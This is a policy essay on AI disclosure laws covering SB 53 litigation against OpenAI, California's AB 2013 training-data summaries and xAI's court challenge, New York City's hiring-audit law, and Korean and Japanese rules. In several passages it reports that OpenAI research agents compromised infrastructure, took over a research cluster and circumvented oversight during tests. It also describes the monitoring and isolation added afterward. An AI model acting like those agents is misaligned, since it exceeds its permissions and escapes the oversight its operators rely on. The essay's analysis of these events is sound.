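A plaintiff can use a developer's published safety promises in at least three ways. One is to prove deception by comparing the promise with the developer's conduct, as Bonta does with OpenAI's assurances about oversight. The promise does not have to appear in a document that SB 53 requires, but a mandatory framework is convenient evidence because it is public, dated and official.

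A developer's description of a danger can also show that it foresaw the danger. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. SB 53 could supply more such evidence, since a framework must address the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A developer that has written about that risk will struggle to convince a judge that it was unforeseeable. The California Legislature also stated in the act that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A plaintiff arguing that careless testing is unfair could quote that sentence, although it creates no duty by itself.

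The third way is to treat a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have generally let plaintiffs base such claims on other statutes, even some they could not sue under directly, unless the legislature barred it. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the law also preserves other remedies. A customer who lost money could therefore ask a court to order a developer to follow its framework. Developers would reply that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. If the customer won that argument, the law's small fine would matter much less.

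All of this makes candor risky, and that risk is the cost labeled e in the deterrence comparison. For example, OpenAI said in its August account that, after the attack, it tested how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during its hacking test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. This finding is very useful to other developers, but a plaintiff can also use it to argue that OpenAI left off a protection it already had, so a cautious lawyer would have wanted to cut the passage.

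But withholding information also carries legal risk. The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 admitted ones is among the most damaging allegations in the state's case, and OpenAI could have avoided it by publishing the full number. A company that expects investigators to obtain its records has less to gain from leaving things out. The suits therefore give developers reasons both to disclose and to withhold, and the effect on future disclosure will depend a lot on whether courts treat OpenAI's frankness in August as an admission or as a point in its favor.

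### What prompted the safety changes

OpenAI announced most of its changes within five weeks of identifying its role in the attack.

| Announced in 2026 | Change | Reason that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Strict controls on research computers, at a cost to research speed | The attack |
| 28 July | Research model behind most of the activity deactivated and encrypted | The attack |
| 7 August | Slower work on Astra, and a pause in activities below a stricter security standard | Astra's possibly Critical hacking ability |
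| 18 August | Two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, a longer hold on the largest planned run, stronger isolation and wider monitoring | The attack, Astra and rapid research progress |
| 26 August | Clearer rules on escalating warnings and stopping runs, and training to make agents stop safely when a task is impossible | The attack |

The lawsuits cannot have directly caused any of these steps, because the plaintiffs filed them in November, and the FTC's subpoenas also came too late. The letter of 3 August preceded some of the announcements, but OpenAI had already begun the most disruptive step. Immediately after the attack, it paused work on its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's lawyers must have expected litigation from the first day, which may have added urgency, though no public evidence shows how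 much.

Publicity explains the disclosures better than it explains the new safeguards. OpenAI promised a technical report while executives and journalists were complaining about how little it had told them. In early August, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the affair was costing the company millions. A few million is about as trivial to OpenAI as SB 53's fine, so the fear that a damaged reputation would later lose it customers or staff would have been a stronger motive.

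The attack itself explains the safeguards well enough. Agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and any company would want to prevent a repeat, even if nobody outside found out. OpenAI repeatedly gives the attack as a reason for the safeguards, and they match the failures it describes. It extended its monitors to cover the tests, which they had not done before, and wrote clearer rules for passing on warnings because staff had not passed on the ones from May.

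A written commitment seems to have mattered most in the case of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded it could not rule out Critical hacking ability and slowed development until it had adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required this. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said it may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically over its hacking ability. OpenAI kept a commitment that delayed its own model, which is stronger evidence than publishing a new document would be.

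SB 53 deserves only a little of the credit. It may have made the promise harder to abandon, if the Preparedness Framework still counts as OpenAI's framework under the act. But OpenAI wrote the promise before SB 53 existed, and ignoring that promise after the attack on Hugging Face would have been reckless. OpenAI did not mention the act in any of its explanations for the changes.

The law looks less effective in the months before the attack. Since January, OpenAI had been legally required to describe how it managed the risk of models circumventing oversight. It already had monitoring tools that could have caught the agents, but it did not run them on these tests. Having to describe its safeguards did not lead the company to notice this gap, or at least not to close it in time.

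The lawsuits may have more influence over how long the changes last. Monitoring and isolation are expensive, and the pressure to relax them will grow as the attack recedes into the past and competitors release new models. If Bonta wins an order that requires particular safeguards, OpenAI will need a judge's permission to drop them, whereas it can drop safeguards that are only in its framework by publishing a new version and explaining why.

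## California's training data law: short summaries and a court challenge

The Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using to sue OpenAI, is also the most likely way to enforce AB 2013, a second California disclosure law. Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites but sets no penalty of its own, so it is a good test of what a duty to publish can do when there is almost no fine for breaking it.

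### The twelve items

A summary must cover twelve items, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which "general ranges" are enough
- the types of data
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
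- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers that doesn't identify individuals
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
- when the developer collected the data
- when it first used the datasets
- whether it used synthetic data, which AI models generate.

The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies a system. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power. An outsider who finds no summary from a company with a public chatbot can therefore be fairly sure the company has broken the law, whereas outsiders can rarely be that sure of a violation of SB 53.

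A vague summary is harder to judge, because the act doesn't say how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced this phrase to a dispute over the bill. A legislative committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data an AI product used. Opponents replied that the bill threatened trade secrets and defined its terms poorly. Legislators then changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact figures and limited the bill to generative AI.

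### How the state could enforce it

The state could treat a missing or inadequate summary as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation, or about two seconds of OpenAI's revenue. As in the Hugging Face case, the total would depend on how a court counted violations, and nobody knows whether it would count by missing item, model or user. Developers would probably worry more about a court order to publish a fuller summary.

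Few private plaintiffs could show that a missing disclosure had cost them money. An illustrator whose drawings a developer used without permission has a grievance about the use, but probably lost no money because the developer's summary was vague. Even a successful plaintiff could win only restitution or a court order, so Shen and colleagues think people like the illustrator have more reason to sue under copyright or privacy law.

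California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The department does not appear to have announced action against any developer.

### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston says Anthropic's statement is the longest of the group. The table compares the two but omits the item about purpose.

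| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | Web crawling, third parties, labeling services, users who opted in |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| Copyright and similar rights | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Data "may include" material that others have rights to |
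| Bought or licensed | Access through partnerships | Some data from commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | May be present | "Incidentally" present in internet data |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be present | May be present, if the sources contain it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Some detail, such as tools that obscure sensitive data |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | For public data, refers readers to each model's documentation |
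| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used |

Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) points out that neither company names a specific dataset. Some of their answers are also of little use. Johnston estimates that Anthropic's figure of "billions" of tokens (the word fragments that models process) is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand, since Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. Johnston also couldn't find the data collection period in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-3 in 2020. Presumably it counted only the systems that the law covers.

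Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Google says that some datasets "also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", while OpenAI says only that its datasets "may" include such information. Google also says that it uses copyrighted material under licenses "or pursuant to law", which would cover any lawful use. xAI lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, and Johnston considers its statement as vague as the others.

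None of these accounts describes a statement from Meta. As of 16 January, Goodwin had found documents only from OpenAI and Anthropic, so other developers may have posted theirs late. If Meta never posted one, it broke the law more plainly than its competitors did, and it seems to have faced no consequences.

The statements gave readers very little new information. An archived privacy policy from Anthropic already listed public internet data, licensed datasets, and data from users and crowd workers. Anthropic's AB 2013 statement added some detail on processing. OpenAI's statement added two dates and a rough size, and Google's added the admission about consumer data.

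Copyright lawsuits have revealed much more. They exposed Anthropic's downloads of pirated books from collections such as LibGen, which its AB 2013 statement doesn't specifically mention. Johnston also found no clear reference in the statement to the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. But lawsuits don't always lead to full disclosure either. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, which the judge called "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

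No developer seems to have said that it dropped, licensed or filtered a dataset because of AB 2013. Johnston doubts that Anthropic examined its data to write its statement. An AI detector classified the whole text as AI-generated, and the document's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Johnston also asked Claude to write a deliberately vague statement for a hypothetical lab, and it produced some nearly identical phrases. This is the strongest evidence, because a text that would suit an invented company can't contain much information about the real one.

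### The same company under European rules

The EU also requires summaries of training data, but it provides a template and can impose large fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and covers one model. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic data. It says the crawled data goes back to about March 2013, five years before the date in the California statement. Both dates could be right if other organizations collected the older pages, but the California statement does not indicate this.

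The timing suggests that the fines mattered. The EU duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026. OpenAI dated the first versions of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 29 and 30 July 2026, when both models were already on the market. The extra detail is probably due more to the template than to the fines, because the template requires companies to tick a box for the size of their data, which rules out vague answers such as "a variety of techniques".

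Even so, the European summary omits the details copyright owners would most like. The template calls for the most relevant domain names that OpenAI crawled, but OpenAI instead listed types of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". It chose "Other" when asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders.

### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of data disclosure laws to three gaps. One is the *specification gap* between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her novel needs a way to search the training data, because a statement that the data may include copyrighted works does not answer her question. Checking whether the data represents the population requires a large sample or the whole dataset. For some goals, such as ensuring that a model is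 unbiased, even full access would not be enough. Developers can correct for a skewed dataset during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

In December 2025, an OpenAI representative told California legislators that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

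The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone does to enforce it. Shen and colleagues take their evidence from American nutrition labels, which AI transparency advocates often cite as an example to follow. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the responsible agencies later abandoned random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency or set a standard format for its summaries. The summaries are also harder to check than a vitamin count, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it and can reproduce passages that were never in its training data.

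The *impact gap* is the gap between disclosure and changed practice. For disclosure to change practice, readers have to understand the information and have a better alternative, which is hard to find when most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies also have to respond as lawmakers intended. When US food companies had to disclose sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were unlikely to be punished for over-reporting. Similarly, a developer can protect itself by writing "may include copyrighted material", whatever its data contains.

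Shen and colleagues' direct evidence about AB 2013 comes from the law's text, its history and the first statements. The rest of their case comes from other industries. They wrote too early to measure whether developers changed their data practices, so their third gap was partly a prediction, which no public evidence has contradicted in the eleven months since.

#### When silence is the rational choice

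Shen and colleagues add that a developer may rationally decide not to comply, because a truthful summary could invite copyright or privacy claims far more costly than the penalty for not disclosing. This is the cost labeled e in the deterrence comparison. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books suggests how large it could be. At $2,500 per violation, AB 2013 penalties would reach that amount after 600,000 violations. If a truthful summary raised the chance of such a settlement by one percentage point, it would add $15 million in expected costs, equal to the penalties for 6,000 violations.

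However, most of the well-known developers published vague statements, which is safer than publishing nothing. A vague statement gives copyright owners almost as little to use as silence does, and it leaves the state with a much weaker case.

### SpaceXAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company is now called SpaceXAI. It described AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

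The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that trade secrets can count as property if their owner had reasonable grounds to expect confidentiality. The law also covers models released before it was enacted, which helps xAI's case. But xAI must also show that the law forces it to reveal something valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. xAI replies that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

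California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This is a good defense in court, but it could weaken the law. If the state wins by arguing that AB 2013 requires very little, it will have a harder time demanding more from the next developer that posts four vague paragraphs.

#### The free-speech claim

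xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply:

- **Rational basis**, the most lenient, generally lets the government require companies to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information. The Supreme Court applied this approach in a case called *Zauderer*.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires a substantial government interest and a law no more extensive than necessary.
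- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling interest and a very close fit, which few laws achieve.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that the law's exemptions discriminate by content, that legislators acted partly out of concern about bias in AI, which is a controversial subject, and that *Zauderer* should cover only advertising or similar commercial speech. Sokhansanj finds the first argument weak and notes that the statute doesn't ask about bias. Bonta calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A supporting brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argues for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products.

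Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The state called the ruling a "key win", but Bernal found "a distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win its free-speech claim, according to the text of the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He did not decide whether the state had any purpose beyond transparency itself. He also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that the law was too vague.

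xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, and the case in the lower court is on hold. Meanwhile developers still have to post their summaries.

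#### What a broad ruling would do

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and found that it failed. The article mentions SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Sokhansanj adds that xAI's reasoning could also apply to financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosures. SB 53 might be more exposed than AB 2013 because it makes developers describe their judgments about catastrophic risk, which are harder to call purely factual than the size of a dataset.

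A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would threaten other laws less, since SB 53, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets. But even if California wins this appeal, its other laws could become more vulnerable. A decision confirming intermediate scrutiny would give companies firmer grounds to sue than the lenient test the state prefers. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting the law, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that a win could have tremendous consequences.

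### Why sue over a rule with no fine

Neither the fine nor the cost of complying as developers now do can explain xAI's suit. xAI hired the law firm Clement & Murphy, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's xAI sues to block AI training disclosure law* (2026). Every $1 million it spends on lawyers would cover 400 violations at the maximum penalty. In January xAI told the court that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), but by then its competitors had complied by publishing a few paragraphs.

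xAI may fear that the state will later demand real detail. It may also want a precedent against disclosure laws in general. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that one could plausibly say the company doesn't want "government disclosure requirements for AI, period". Rashkovich is an opponent, but the company's other litigation fits this reading. In April 2026 xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. Both motives imply that xAI expects disclosure laws to become expensive, even if this one is cheap today.

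xAI also posted a summary while it was asking a court to strike down the duty to post one. If it had weighed only the fine, it could have ignored the law. It may have worried that open defiance would hurt its case, or its lawyers may simply treat a statute as binding until a court blocks it. Whatever the reason, AB 2013 produced a document from a company that strongly objected to it, though the document contained little.

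The suit also burdens the state, which has spent almost a year defending a law it has apparently never enforced. Rashkovich warned that if companies keep asking courts for injunctions, disclosure laws could stop and restart unpredictably while AI models rapidly improve.

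## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Unlike AB 2013, New York City's Local Law 144 sets its own fines, and it requires measurements from companies instead of a description. An employer that uses automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial hiring software.

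The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. That amount is trivial for a large bank or retailer. The paper also notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. If the city counted applicants, an employer that screened 10,000 people without telling them could owe almost $15 million, but the city does not appear to have tried this.

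### Who has to act

The rule applies to employers and employment agencies. It covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, and remote jobs attached to one, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool, though a general notice on the employer's careers page is enough for job applicants.

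The vendor that built the tool has no duty to get it audited. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. SB 53 and AB 2013, by contrast, bind the company that develops the model. The difference matters because an employer can stop using a biased tool but usually can't repair it, since neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings.

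### What the audit calculates

For a tool that picks which candidates go forward, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = candidates selected / candidates assessed

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The table shows three groups from a worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York*.

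| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this minimum or any other. In the second example in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking other laws.

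Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's first example, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to Native American women, who are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit it. The summary must still give their number and selection rate, and a reader could use these to work out the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason.

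Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues warn in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that missing demographic data could conceal violations of the four-fifths rule. The city's example excludes 250 people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. If 60 of them were Black and the tool had selected 15 of those 60, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.80, assuming the selection rate for white applicants stayed the same.

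### How employers decide whether the law applies

A tool is covered only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's final rules of April 2023, this means that the employer does one of three things with the tool's score or ranking:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

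Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30% each. The other gives interviews 40% and the score 30%. Only the first needs an audit, and only the employer knows the weights. Few companies write them down, so a lawyer and a hiring manager may decide in a private conversation whether an audit is needed.

Jacob Metcalf, one of Wright's co-authors, told the Wall Street Journal that the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it covers them, according to a summary of the article by NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants. The original proposal would have made employers audit most of these tools. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that after the final rules narrowed the definition of a covered tool, several clients of one lawyer set aside their planned audits because they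 reasoned that their staff were involved enough in hiring decisions to put them out of scope. The fine hadn't changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that the definition affected their decisions.

### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the law in its first autumn. They recruited 155 Cornell University students and trained them to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

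The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but publication rates were about as low among the 267 that had openings, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit might not use such tools, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, might have had an audit done and hidden the result, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. SB 53's computing threshold creates the same problem.

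The sample leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, so results may differ for retail and warehouse jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. Neither limit explains why the students found so few audits, because employers have to post those publicly.

The employers' replies are the best evidence of why audits were missing. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but others may have misread the rules. Several companies told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

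The published audits did little to help applicants. Students looking for them often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants would also need to know how biased human reviewers would be, which no employer has to measure.

### The results that employers held back

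Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the results.

One employer took its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York. By September 2024, a public tracker listed about 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

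The auditors' accounts are second-hand and don't include numbers, but they fit the employers' incentives. An audit uses the same calculations as a discrimination lawyer would, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has published evidence a plaintiff could use. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination suit could cost far more than the city's fine. Their example is weak support for this, because the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled its federal age-discrimination case for $365,000, less than the theoretical yearly maximum under Local Law 144. But a class action could cost much more, and employers had little reason to expect the city to fine them at all.

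### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how public agencies perform, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations are unproven, and one company could account for several of them. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits,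 so they were probably among the more conscientious, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and had received none by September 2024. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the total as two in two years. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 line, three-quarters were misrouted, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call had been routed correctly, few complaints would have come in, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

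Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors later concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. If the auditors are right, DCWP chose to wait for complaints. It had some excuse. It had testified that it was not "a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job. The city's technology office could have helped, but DCWP made little use of it.

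DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could easily have missed violations because it relied on complaints to find them and received few.

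Soon after that response, in early 2026, Sam Levine, the former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the agency more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms profit from such warnings, and DCWP does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144, so it is too early to say that enforcement has changed.

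### Effects on the makers of the tools

Some vendors commissioned audits that the law didn't require of them, presumably to reassure customers. A month after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had found 19 published audits, five of them from vendors. Several employers then posted their vendor's report as their own, so the 18 audits in the later search included only 13 different ones. Sharing a report is cheap, but one based on many employers' data may show little about how the tool treats applicants at any one of them. City rules let an employer rely on pooled data only if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

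The law also created business for auditors. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm, Eticas, built to streamline these audits.

Some evidence suggests that vendors lost business in the city. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that employers had stopped using some AI tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Paradox.ai, which makes recruiting software, said many clients had raised concerns, and its marketing chief feared that companies would decide on "No AI at all". None of these accounts includes figures. Other employers may have kept their tools but reduced the tools' official weight in hiring decisions, which would be symbolic compliance.

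Employers made a real change in conduct by dropping tools even though the city had not fined anyone. It is unclear whether this helped applicants. Schulman's clients worried that returning to alumni networks and word of mouth would make their pool of candidates less diverse. Applicants gained if the abandoned tools were worse than human recruiters, but nobody has measured this.

No public evidence shows that a vendor retrained or redesigned a product because of the law. The high published ratios can't show it either, because employers choose which results to publish and no central archive tracks tools from year to year. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. That could eventually put pressure on vendors, but only if customers insist on better results.

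### Would larger fines have helped?

Defenders of small fines can argue that Local Law 144 failed because employers could decide that it didn't cover them and because the city waited for complaints. The figures mostly support this. Nearly nine in ten of the employers that answered the survey said they were out of scope, and a fine of any size is irrelevant to an employer that really is out of scope. DCWP also missed almost all of the problems that the state's auditors found at companies that had published their audits.

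Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit costs $20,000 and an employer without one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying the yearly maximum fine of $547,500. The expected fine is about $550. Multiplying the maximum by ten raises that to about $5,500, still far less than the audit costs. Raising the chance of punishment to 10%, with the original maximum, brings the expected fine to almost $55,000, and the employer gets the audit. Under SB 53, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would be less than the assumed cost of complying, so better enforcement could do more in New York than in California.

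The reply is weaker for employers with bad results, which are the results applicants most need to see. The auditors' clients who withheld their reports used tools that the law covered and had already paid for the audits, so neither the law's definition nor the cost of an audit can explain why they didn't publish. If publishing would add $1 million in expected legal costs, even a guaranteed fine of $547,500 would not persuade them to do it.

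The size of the fine also affects how employers read the definition. A lawyer who thinks a tool is probably out of scope can safely say so when a mistake costs at most a few hundred thousand dollars and the city rarely checks, but would be more careful if a mistake could cost $50 million. Scope, enforcement and the fine are therefore harder to separate than the reply suggests, though scope and enforcement look like the bigger problems here.

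Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by what they do, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. They would also require employers to post audits in a standard format in one place. These changes would make missing audits much easier to spot, even with the same fine. To get employers to publish bad results, the city would probably need either a penalty larger than what they fear losing in a lawsuit or some legal protection for those that publish. Legal protection would take away evidence that rejected applicants could use in court.

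## South Korea and Japan: very small fines and none

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026). SB 53's maximum is about fifty times that, at $1 million, and OpenAI takes in $20,000 roughly every sixteen seconds. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no fines. Both governments expected companies to cooperate anyway, but by August 2026 OpenAI had not finished naming a representative in Korea, and in November a Japanese government working group reported that some companies had not cooperated with official inquiries.

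### What the Korean act requires

Park (2026) explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the act initially moved toward EU-style rules that cover AI across all industries. Companies must tell users in advance when a service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, the act's term for AI in sensitive uses. They must also label generative AI output, and users must be able to clearly recognize the label on a deepfake. The law firm Shin & Kim notes exceptions for when the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

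Developers of the largest models have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, keep a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations, as in SB 53, so outsiders have the same trouble telling which models the duty covers. High-impact AI has its own safety duties, but officials interpret the category narrowly. The act's list of high-impact uses includes student assessment, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, but the government said in January that only highly autonomous vehicles currently qualified, the news agency AJP reported.

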